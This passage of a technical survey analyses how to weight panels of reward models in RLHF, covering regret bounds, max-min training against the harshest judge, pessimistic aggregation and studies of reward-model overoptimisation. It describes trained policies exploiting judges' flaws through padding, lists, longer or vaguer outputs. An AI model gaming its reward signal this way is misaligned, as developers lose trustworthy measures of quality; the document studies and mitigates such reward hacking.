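When a policy reacts to the weights, hedging can also be much better than its regret suggests. Suppose the policy always exploits whichever of four judges has the most weight, just as the opponent in the earlier example gave the leading expert a loss of 1 in every round. Over 10,000 outputs, Hedge then loses about 2,531 and each judge loses 2,500. A developer might conclude from these figures that any single judge would have done slightly better.

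Had Hedge committed to any one of the four judges, that judge would always have had the most weight, and the policy would have exploited it on every output, for a total loss of 10,000. Hedge's policy regret is therefore about −7,469. This advantage comes entirely from spreading the weight. The heaviest judge always holds at least a quarter of it, so no set of weights can lose less than 2,500 against this policy. Fixed equal weights lose exactly 2,500, which is 31 less than Hedge loses.

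A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose the policy benefits from padding only while A, B and C together hold at least half the weight. Suppose also that all four judges, including D, have a loss of 0.5 on heavily padded text and 0.05 on ordinary text. Hedge starts with equal weights, so the policy pads. All the judges then lose equally, so the weights never change. Hedge loses 5,000 with zero regret, while using D alone would have led to a loss of 500. Checking every output does not reveal this, because the policy never writes the ordinary text it would have written under D alone.

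### Holding choices fixed in batches

A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent choices. Arora and colleagues say that an opponent has memory m if the loss in a round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Their method works with any algorithm whose ordinary regret against an adaptive opponent is at most R(J) over J rounds. The learner divides the T rounds into batches of length τ > m and keeps one choice throughout each batch. The algorithm receives only the batch's average loss and treats the batch as a single round.

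The proof adds up three costs.

- Over T/τ batches, the algorithm's regret is at most R(T/τ). Each unit of average loss stands for τ rounds, so this contributes τR(T/τ).
- After the first m rounds of a batch, every choice the opponent can remember is the same. It then reacts exactly as it would if the learner had made that choice from the beginning. Ordinary regret and policy regret can therefore differ only in the first m rounds of each batch, by at most 1 per round, which contributes at most Tm/τ.
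- An incomplete batch at the end costs at most τ.

So policy regret is at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best τ grows like T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and policy regret is of order T^(1/(2−q)). For algorithms with regret of order √T, q is 1/2 and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

For EXP3 with k options, Arora and colleagues use the bound R(J) = √(7Jk ln k). With four judges, 10,000 outputs and a memory of one output, the best batch length is about 10, and policy regret is at most about 2,980, or 0.30 per output. The bound per output depends on the ratio of the number of outputs, T, to the memory length, m, so a memory of 100 outputs would require a million outputs for the same bound. A bound of 0.1 per output requires roughly 260,000 outputs for each output of memory.

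A bandit algorithm suits this problem because the developer can find out how B would do in charge only by putting B in charge for a batch. The developer can compute every judge's error on each checked output, but the policy wrote all those outputs for the judge that was in charge at the time.

*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3). This holds even when the opponent's memory is 1 and the learner sees every option's current loss. In the paper's construction, each round's loss is a hidden amount that depends on the previous choice, plus a penalty of 1 if the learner has just changed option, so seeing the other options' current losses reveals only the penalty. The constant in the bound is tiny (at T = 10,000 the lower bound on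 regret is less than 0.1), so the result is informative only about the rate of growth.

The higher rate comes from not knowing how the opponent would have reacted to other choices, not from the charge for changing alone. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) points out that a learner that sees all the losses can still achieve √T regret if the opponent fixes its losses in advance and only adds a charge for each change of option.

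### Whether both kinds of regret can be low

A developer can't always keep both regret and policy regret low, as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. Their counterexample has two options, A and B, and uses gains instead of losses. After two consecutive rounds of A, choosing A again earns 1/2 and choosing B earns 1. In all other cases, both options earn 0.

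In this game, reducing ordinary regret makes the learner earn less. The best plan is to choose A every time, which earns about 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because in nearly every round B would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. A learner that repeats the pattern A, A, B has essentially no ordinary regret, since B would never have earned more than the learner did. But it earns only about 3,333, so its policy regret is about 1,667.

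The conflict disappears if the opponent pursues its own interests in a suitable way. Arora and colleagues consider two players who both use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that changing the other player's last m moves would make little difference to what the algorithm does next. Hedge and EXP3 both qualify. Both players then also have low policy regret, of order m√T. However, this theorem uses a narrower definition of policy regret, which compares the player's results with what would have happened if it had switched to a fixed option m rounds earlier, not at the start.

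Weights chosen to oppose the policy create a game of this general kind, but it is unclear whether a language model in training behaves like a stable, low-regret player. Small updates make it somewhat stable from one step to the next. A policy that exploits the judge with the most weight is unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can make it switch entirely to exploiting a different judge.

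### Limits on how the opponent reacts

Hu and colleagues instead allow the reaction unlimited memory but limit its size. Let εₜ be the most that the learner's past choices can change any option's expected loss in round t. They assume that, over any n consecutive rounds, the εₜ sum to at most a constant times √n. Regret and policy regret against a fixed option then differ by at most the sum of εₜ over all T rounds, so a learner with regret of order √T also has policy regret of order √T.

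Over 10,000 rounds, the assumption allows a total reaction of at most a constant times 100. The policy that exploits the judge with the most weight has a total reaction of 10,000, because a judge's loss in every round can change from 0 to 1 depending on earlier rounds. Ordinary training probably breaks the assumption too. A KL penalty of fixed strength may keep the reaction small on each output, but if the reaction never shrinks, the total still grows in proportion to T.

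Two papers study opponents that react in Markov games, which are more complicated environments. A Markov game runs in episodes of several steps, and at each step both players' actions affect the next state. The learner chooses a strategy for each episode, and the opponent's behaviour may depend on that strategy and earlier ones.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that bounding the opponent's memory is not enough here. If the opponent can change how it reacts from one episode to the next, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow exponentially with episode length. Even if the opponent always follows the same rule and remembers only the learner's current strategy, the learner may have to try nearly every strategy, because the opponent's response to one may reveal nothing about its response to another.

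The same problem could affect a developer searching for the best fixed weights. There are 1,771 ways to divide the weight among four judges in steps of 5%, and 176,851 in steps of 1%. If the policy's reaction to one division did not help predict its reaction to a neighbouring one, the developer would have to test them all.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it responds the same way at a given state and step to any two of the learner's strategies that agree there. Policy regret of order √T is then possible. This is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's rule stays the same over time, so what the learner discovers in one episode remains useful later.

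Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same rate when the learner cannot see the full state of the game, provided that similar strategies produce similar responses. The algorithm keeps one strategy for a long stretch of episodes, called an epoch, and discards the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch while the opponent adjusts. After every later episode it tests its model of the game, and it ends the epoch early if the data do not fit. Without this test, one badly informed choice could last for a constant fraction of all episodes. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on √T here, even against an opponent that does not react. Planning the best strategy is computationally intractable in general, so the result is more statistical than practical.

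Smoothness is a plausible assumption for judges' weights, since training with 40% of the weight on A should usually give much the same policy as training with 41%. The assumption could fail near the weight at which exploiting A becomes worthwhile, because a small increase there might change the policy's behaviour abruptly.

### The memory of a trained policy

These papers do not discuss reward models, so applying their idea of memory to training is an inference. Under a strict reading of that idea, a policy in training has unlimited memory, because its parameters result from every update so far, and each update depended on the ensemble weights at the time.

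Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) give evidence in *Fresh in memory* that old training leaves lasting traces. They trained a small language model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to tell facts in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, a newly trained classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But the batching theorem only requires that old choices stop affecting the losses, so a trace in the activations does no harm if it has no effect on the policy's outputs.

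Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, provide more direct evidence, because they measured output quality, using a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained a policy in four rounds, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in each. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and average quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When each round restarted from a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning, quality improved from round to round. Partial resets, which mixed the old and new parameters, helped on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

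A middle possibility is that the influence of old weights fades gradually. Arora's paper covers opponents whose memory of each past strategy shrinks by a factor γ per episode. The learner then needs a warm-up of about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change of strategy, which is about 990 episodes when γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000. A KL penalty might make a policy's memory fade this way by pulling the policy back towards the original model. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues does not settle this, because in the runs that continued from an earlier policy, the penalty pulled towards that policy rather than the original model.

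A developer could bound the memory completely by resetting the policy to a checkpoint at the start of every batch and keeping one judge in charge throughout it. If nothing else carries over, the outputs depend only on the current judge, and the Tm/τ term disappears from the batching bound. With EXP3 and four judges, a guarantee of 0.1 per output would still take about 3,900 restarts, because the guarantee has to hold even if the policy's reactions change arbitrarily from batch to batch. In practice, a policy that starts from the same checkpoint with the same prompts should react similarly to a given judge each time, so a few trial runs per judge might be enough to choose among the four.

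Earlier rounds can still influence later ones after the policy restarts. Wolf and colleagues, for example, trained their later reward models on answers from earlier policies. Restarts also change the guarantee's comparison to one with a single judge whose policy restarts just as often, but one long run against that judge would give the policy much more time to find the judge's flaws. Wolf and colleagues also note that returning to the checkpoint each time limits how far the policy can improve.

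## Weights that favour the harshest judge

The policy's reaction to the weights undermines any comparison with the best judge. A developer can avoid this problem by training the policy to do well with whichever judge scores it lowest, instead of trying to find the most accurate judge. Hedge's regret bound then still applies in full, and nobody has to check an outcome.

### Scores in place of errors

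Let rᵢ(π) be the average score, from 0 to 1, that judge i gives to the outputs of policy π. In each round of training, the developer multiplies judge i's weight by exp(−η rᵢ(πₜ)), where πₜ is the current policy. This is Hedge with the judge's score in place of its error. The update shifts weight from judges that score the policy highly to the harshest judge. The developer only has to run the judges to compute it.

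Weighting by harshness sometimes has the same effect as weighting by accuracy. If judge A overrates padding and the policy has begun to pad, A loses weight under the accuracy rule because its scores are wrong, and under the harshness rule because they are high. But suppose judge D gives 0.1 to every correct answer that contains computer code. Weighting by accuracy on checked outcomes would soon remove nearly all of D's weight. Under the harshness rule, D gains weight whenever the policy writes code, and the policy learns to avoid code.

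### The max-min theorem

The *max-min value* v* is the highest score a policy can secure from whichever judge rates it lowest:

v* = max over π of (min over i of rᵢ(π)).

The policies include mixtures, which pick one of several policies at random and follow it. Suppose training runs for T rounds and produces the policies π₁ to π_T. The *averaged policy* draws one of these at random each time someone uses it, so its score from any judge is the average of that judge's scores for π₁ to π_T.

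Let R₁ be the regret of the weights, which Hedge bounds. Let R₂ be the regret of the policy player: what the best fixed policy would have scored against the same sequence of weights, minus what π₁ to π_T scored. The theorem is that

worst score of the averaged policy ≥ v* − (R₁ + R₂)/T.

To prove it, let S be the total weighted score over all rounds, Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ(t) rᵢ(πₜ). For the weights, S is a total loss, so Hedge keeps it within R₁ of the smallest total for any single judge:

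S ≤ min over i of Σₜ rᵢ(πₜ) + R₁.

The minimum on the right is T times the averaged policy's worst score. S is the policy player's total gain, so it falls at most R₂ short of what any fixed policy would have gained. The policy that achieves the max-min value scores at least v* with every judge, and therefore with every weighted average of the judges, so it would have gained at least Tv*. Hence S ≥ Tv* − R₂. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by T gives the theorem.

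Ordinary regret is enough here, even though each player reacts to the other. The bound on the weights compares S with the scores each judge gave the policies that training produced, and the averaged policy consists of those same policies. The proof therefore does not depend on what the policy would have become under a different judge.

With four judges and 10,000 rounds, R₁ is at most 83, which lowers the guaranteed score by 0.008. A developer willing to lose 0.1 needs only about 70 rounds. If training finds the best policy for the current weights in every round, R₂ is at most zero, and if it always comes within 0.05 of the best, R₂/T is at most 0.05. The guarantee still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty lowers every judge's score by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged, and the penalty on an average of policies is never more than the average of their penalties.

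The argument comes from Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), which studies a repeated game between a learner using essentially the Hedge algorithm and an environment that always makes the reply that hurts the learner most. They prove that each side's average play is nearly optimal, which also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem: in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the result is the same whichever side commits to its (possibly random) strategy first. In this application, the learner sets the ensemble's weights and the policy in training is the environment.

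The least certain part is R₂, because nobody has proved that reinforcement learning on a large language model has low regret. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same theorem to a game in which two policies compete to produce the answer that raters prefer. If each player has regret R, the averaged policy is within 2R/T of optimal. They warn that training two neural networks against each other is notoriously unstable, and avoid it by proving that one policy can play against itself. A panel of judges lacks the symmetry this requires, but only one of its two players is a neural network, since the other is a short list of weights.

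### Which kinds of true quality the theorem protects

Suppose true quality is a weighted average of the judges' scores, with fixed, nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The averaged policy's true quality is then the same weighted average of its scores from the judges, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of those scores. This holds for every such set of weights, so the developer does not need to know the right one.

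The protection can fail when true quality lies outside this set. Consider two judges and a policy that can write only three outputs.

| Output | Judge A | Judge B | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A policy that writes x half the time and y half the time gets an average score of 0.5 from each judge. No policy can average more than 0.5 from both, because the two judges' scores for any output add up to at most 1. Therefore v* is 0.5. If true quality were 30% of A's score plus 70% of B's, or any other weighted average of the two, this policy's average true quality would also be 0.5.

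By the true quality in the table, the same policy gets 0, although it could have had 0.4 by writing z. No weighted average of the judges matches the last column, because a value of 0 for x needs all the weight on B, and a value of 0 for y needs all of it on A. The failure comes from using one set of weights for all the outputs, which lets the policy offset B's low score on x with B's high score on y. It does not come from an error that the judges share, since at least one of them is exactly right about each output.

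If true quality is within e of a weighted average on every output, the guarantee weakens by at most e. In the table, the closest weighted average gives each judge half the weight and is wrong by 0.5 on x and y. The guarantee is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is what the policy gets.

The example also shows why the theorem is about the averaged policy. If the policy starts with x, judge A loses a little weight, and y becomes the best reply. Judge B then loses the same amount, and the cycle repeats. In every round, one of the judges scores the current policy 0. Training once against the average weights does not solve this, because x and y tie under equal weights and the policy might settle on x alone. The developer therefore has to keep the earlier versions and sample from them, or train a single model to imitate their pooled outputs.

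### Apprenticeship learning

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this method to train an agent, called the apprentice, from demonstrations. The apprentice watches an expert act but doesn't know what reward the expert's behaviour should earn. They assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features of the situation, such as a car's speed and whether it has hit anything. The features serve as the judges, and their weights are unknown.

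Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on the features.
2. Find a policy that is nearly optimal for the weighted average of the features.
3. Compare the policy with the expert on each feature, and reduce a feature's weight more the better the policy does on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return a random mixture of all the policies found.

The mixture's true value is at least the expert's value plus v*, minus an error that shrinks with more rounds and demonstrations. Here v* is the largest advantage over the expert that a policy can have on every feature at once. It is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert, and the minmax theorem extends this to weights chosen after the policy. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng tried to match the expert's features, so its apprentice did neither much worse nor much better than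 the expert. For k features, it needed on the order of k ln k rounds, compared with ln k for the new method.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a simple driving simulator. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The older algorithm reproduced this behaviour, with 2.23 collisions a second. The new one drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It could ignore the demonstrations because the features already encoded that collisions are bad and speed is good.

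Comparing scores with a reference policy is especially useful for reward models, because only the differences between a model's scores matter. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores changes none of the preferences it predicts, but would stop that model from ever being the harshest judge. Subtracting each judge's average score for a reference policy removes such offsets. The resulting scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles Hedge's regret bound to about 167 for four judges and 10,000 rounds.

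The method also requires that a higher score from any judge be better, other things being equal. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when it is unclear which direction is better, but this forces v* to zero. A policy that improves on the reference according to judge A does worse according to A's negative, so the safest choice is to match the reference. A developer who uses this approach to protect against a judge whose scores are systematically reversed therefore loses any guarantee of improvement.

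Later work has reduced the number of demonstrations such methods need. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that adds a bonus for random behaviour. They prove that its excess error, measured by KL divergence from the expert's behaviour, falls like 1/n with n demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for learning rewards from demonstrations, including Syed and Schapire's, fell like 1/√n.

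### Pessimism about each output

Instead of using one set of weights for the whole policy, a developer can choose new weights for every output. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that does this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against reward models fitted to human preferences.) For an output with scores r₁ to r_N, the aggregate is

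−β ln(mean of exp(−rᵢ/β)),

where β is a positive number.

The formula is the solution to a small game. An adversary chooses weights qᵢ to make the weighted score Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of its weights from equal weights. If q* stands for the weights proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), the adversary's total is

Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ + β KL(q‖equal) = aggregate + β KL(q‖q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The adversary therefore minimises the total by choosing q*, whose weights are proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), and this minimum is the aggregate. Training on the aggregate gives the judges the same weights, because a small rise in judge i's score raises the aggregate by q*ᵢ times as much. Hedge with η = 1/β also produces these weights after one round.

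For large β, exp(−rᵢ/β) is close to 1 − rᵢ/β, and the aggregate approaches the mean score. For small β, the term with the lowest score dominates the sum. The aggregate is always between the lowest score and that score plus β ln N, so it approaches the minimum as β shrinks to zero.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the rule with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it 0, the aggregate behaves as follows.

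| β | Aggregate | Weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 100% |

Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance of the judges' scores from their mean. Hahami and colleagues show that this equals their own aggregate when the scores are normally distributed and the multiple is 1/(2β). With the ten scores above and β = 0.05, the variance rule gives −0.8, although no judge scored the answer below 0. Their aggregate gives 0.08. They still recommend the variance rule for small panels, because a few scores give a poor estimate of the distribution's finer shape.

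In the example with outputs x, y and z, a pessimistic aggregate can select the good output. At β = 1, x and y each score 0.38 and z scores 0.4, so the policy chooses z. At β = 2, x and y rise to 0.44 and the policy returns to them. The minimum rule's guarantee holds whenever the true quality of each output is at least as high as its lowest score. This includes every case where true quality is a weighted average of the scores, even if the weights differ between outputs. The guarantee covers more cases, but the guaranteed value is 0.4 instead of 0.5. If true quality were the average of A and B, the policy would lose 0.1 by choosing z.

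### Maximin training of language models

Four judges and their weighted averages are a small set of possible rewards. Several methods for language models use the much larger set of all reward models that are reasonably consistent with the preference data, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) start from a single reward model, whose last step takes a weighted sum of numbers describing the answer. An adversary may change the learned weights within a region that should contain the correct ones with high probability, but it must choose the same weights for all the policy's answers. Like Syed and Schapire, they score the policy relative to a reference, here a set of acceptable answers, to keep the method from becoming too pessimistic.

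When summarising online posts, the method produced summaries that evaluators preferred to those of standard reinforcement learning in 75% of cases and rated worse in 18%. Against a version of the method without reference answers, the figures were 74% and 17%. When standard training also used the reference answers, the lead shrank to 55% against 39%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the references rather than the adversary. On a dialogue task with less reliable reference answers, the method beat standard training by only 31% to 20%, and the rest were ties.

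Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose a reward model that gives the policy a low score but still fits the preference data well. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover adequately, and that the gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Under mild conditions, solving this problem is equivalent to adding a simple imitation term to *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

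The paper's smallest example has three possible answers, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. A model trained with direct preference optimisation can minimise its loss by never giving b, even if it gives c, which is worthless and does not appear in the data. The imitation term rewards giving a, so giving c no longer achieves an equally low loss.

### The charge of excessive caution

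A larger set of possible rewards is more likely to include the true one, but it also lowers the score a policy can guarantee. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) object to how maximin methods distribute caution across answers. They analyse an adversary that makes one change to the last layer of a reward model, and show that it affects training by applying a single correction to all the answers. An answer that the reward model ranks reliably therefore gets the same penalty as one whose ranking a tiny change could reverse.

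Ono and colleagues instead calculate, for each answer, how far the last layer would have to change before the answer's score crossed the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt. Answers that need only a small change get less weight in training, or a negative weight. With a one-billion-parameter policy, this method's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time according to a stronger evaluator, compared with 47% for the method of Zhang and colleagues and 21% for plain reinforcement learning. With a three-billion-parameter policy, the choice of method made little difference, with win rates of 91%, 90% and 90% respectively.

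Zhang and colleagues defended the shared adversary because, as they prove, it is less pessimistic than a separate penalty for each answer. It does penalise the policy less overall, as in the example with x, y and z, but it does not direct the penalty at the answers that deserve it.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) make a more basic change in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compare the policy with the best policy for each plausible reward and minimise the largest shortfall. They call this shortfall regret, but it is not the regret that Hedge bounds.

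Suppose a reward model scores three answers 1, 0.9 and 0, and an adversary can make the true scores differ from these by a total of up to 2.5. To maximise the worst-case score, a policy has to give each answer a probability of one third, because the adversary will lower the score of whichever answer is most likely. To minimise the worst-case shortfall, the policy gives them probabilities of 48%, 44% and 8%. The adversary now does the most damage by raising the score of an answer the policy rarely chooses, so the policy mainly has to hedge between the two high-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this model of reward errors, minimising the shortfall gives at least as much true quality as maximising the worst-case score whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

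They trained a policy of half a billion parameters and measured quality with a reward model that they did not use for training. At its best point, the shortfall method improved on the starting policy by 1.43, compared with 0.79 for the worst-case-score method. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with no such protection reached 1.20 and 1.27. A simpler version of the shortfall method reached only 1.17, so the advantage over ordinary training depends on the details of the implementation.

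The same change can help when a panel contains a harsh judge. Suppose output u gets 1 from judge A and 0.1 from judge D, while output v gets 0.2 from both. The max-min policy always writes v, giving up 0.8 on A's scale to gain 0.1 on D's. A policy that minimises the worst shortfall writes u about 89% of the time, because D's scores hardly depend on the choice. The max-min theorem also applies here if the developer subtracts from each judge's score the highest average that any policy could get from that judge.

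However, that subtraction favours judges that a policy can exploit. If u is padded text and A's score of 1 is a mistake, the shortfall from ignoring A looks large only because of that mistake, and the max-min policy was right to write v. From scores alone, the developer can't tell a judge that is too harsh from one that is too easily pleased, and would have to check the true quality of some outputs.

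## Fixed panels of reward models under search and training

Most developers who use several reward models choose a rule for combining the scores before training starts and do not change it afterwards. Since 2023, several groups have tested how well the scores from such fixed panels track true quality when training or best-of-n sampling optimises against them. These tests need a measure of true quality that is practical to apply to millions of outputs.

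### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one small model at a time and tracked the policy's true quality, defined as its score from the gold model.

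They used both best-of-n sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

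where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. More training data also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on their training settings.

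The fall in the gold score shows that the reward model's errors were not independent, normally distributed noise added to true quality. With such noise, selecting for high scores would always raise true quality, though by less than the scores suggest (half as much, if quality and noise have equal variance). The errors must have had some other structure, such as faults that become common only among the highest-scoring answers.

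### Three rules for combining five reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated this design with panels. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion. The main experiments used five reward models with 44 million parameters each, all trained on the same comparisons. The models differed only in random seed, which sets the starting values of each model's last layer and the order of its training data. Because human raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels reversed.

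They compared three rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and the mean minus λ times the variance (the uncertainty-weighted rule). An invented example shows how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6 from all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 3 from one, 0.2 from four | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
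| Bad answer that fools all five | 3 from all | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The answer that one model overrates ranks above the good answer under the mean rule, but not under the other two rules. No rule helps when all five models overrate an answer.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the panels' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with the noisy labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

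PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. A small penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which kept quality well below the level reached with the panels.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that the mean rule failed because the policy drifted towards answers that some of the models overrated, as in the table's second row.

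Running five separate reward models takes a lot of compute. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses panels of three models that share most of their parameters, and these still beat a single model. In its tests, averaging worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that even three models that share everything except their last layer do better under PPO than one.

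### Equal accuracy, different errors

Developers build a reward model by *pretraining* a general language model on a large body of text and then *fine-tuning* it on preferences. Coste and colleagues varied the seed only in the later stages, so all five members of a panel shared the same pretraining.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model with five different seeds and fine-tuned each with five more, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

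The differences appeared when one of the models selected outputs. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run gave those choices 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed scored the choices, compared with about a ninth when the scoring model shared the same pretraining. Two models picking the best of 16 summaries agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

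Panels whose members have different pretraining seeds should therefore be harder to exploit, and they were. With the mean rule and best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen by such a panel beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figures were 87.3% for a panel whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model.

Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. The table gives the larger model's average score for summaries from policies trained with three strengths of KL penalty. The panels used the mean rule.

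| Reward model or panel used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 220 million parameters | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One model, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
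| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, every method overoptimised at the lowest penalty, including the most diverse panel. With reward models of 770 million parameters, only the panel with different pretraining seeds kept improving, while with 3 billion parameters every method kept improving.

The choice of models in the ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. Reward models' scores contain arbitrary offsets, which can differ from prompt to prompt and distort any rule based on the lowest or middle score. Eisenstein and colleagues largely removed these offsets by training the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

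### What the panels missed

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the panel whose members had different pretraining seeds, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarising task, summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original became about twice as long. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

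These changes also appeared when the policy trained against individual members, so combining the scores did not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same way on text far from their training data, where the spread of their scores understates how wrong they may be.

A serious limitation of methods that rely on disagreement between reward models is that they miss errors all the models share. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models identically and found that they gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. They propose a training constraint that restricts the policy more tightly when it moves towards answers whose scores vary widely across the ten models. In a simulation with very uneven variances, this cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from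 0.13 to 0.04 without changing the average. But their analysis assumes that errors are independent between answers and average zero. If all ten models overrate lists by the same amount, the variance is low, and the constraint does little to stop the policy from moving towards lists.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and that combining them with a small KL penalty prevents it under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that panels reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. The papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions, since both found that panels beat single models and that reinforcement learning could still overoptimise against a panel.

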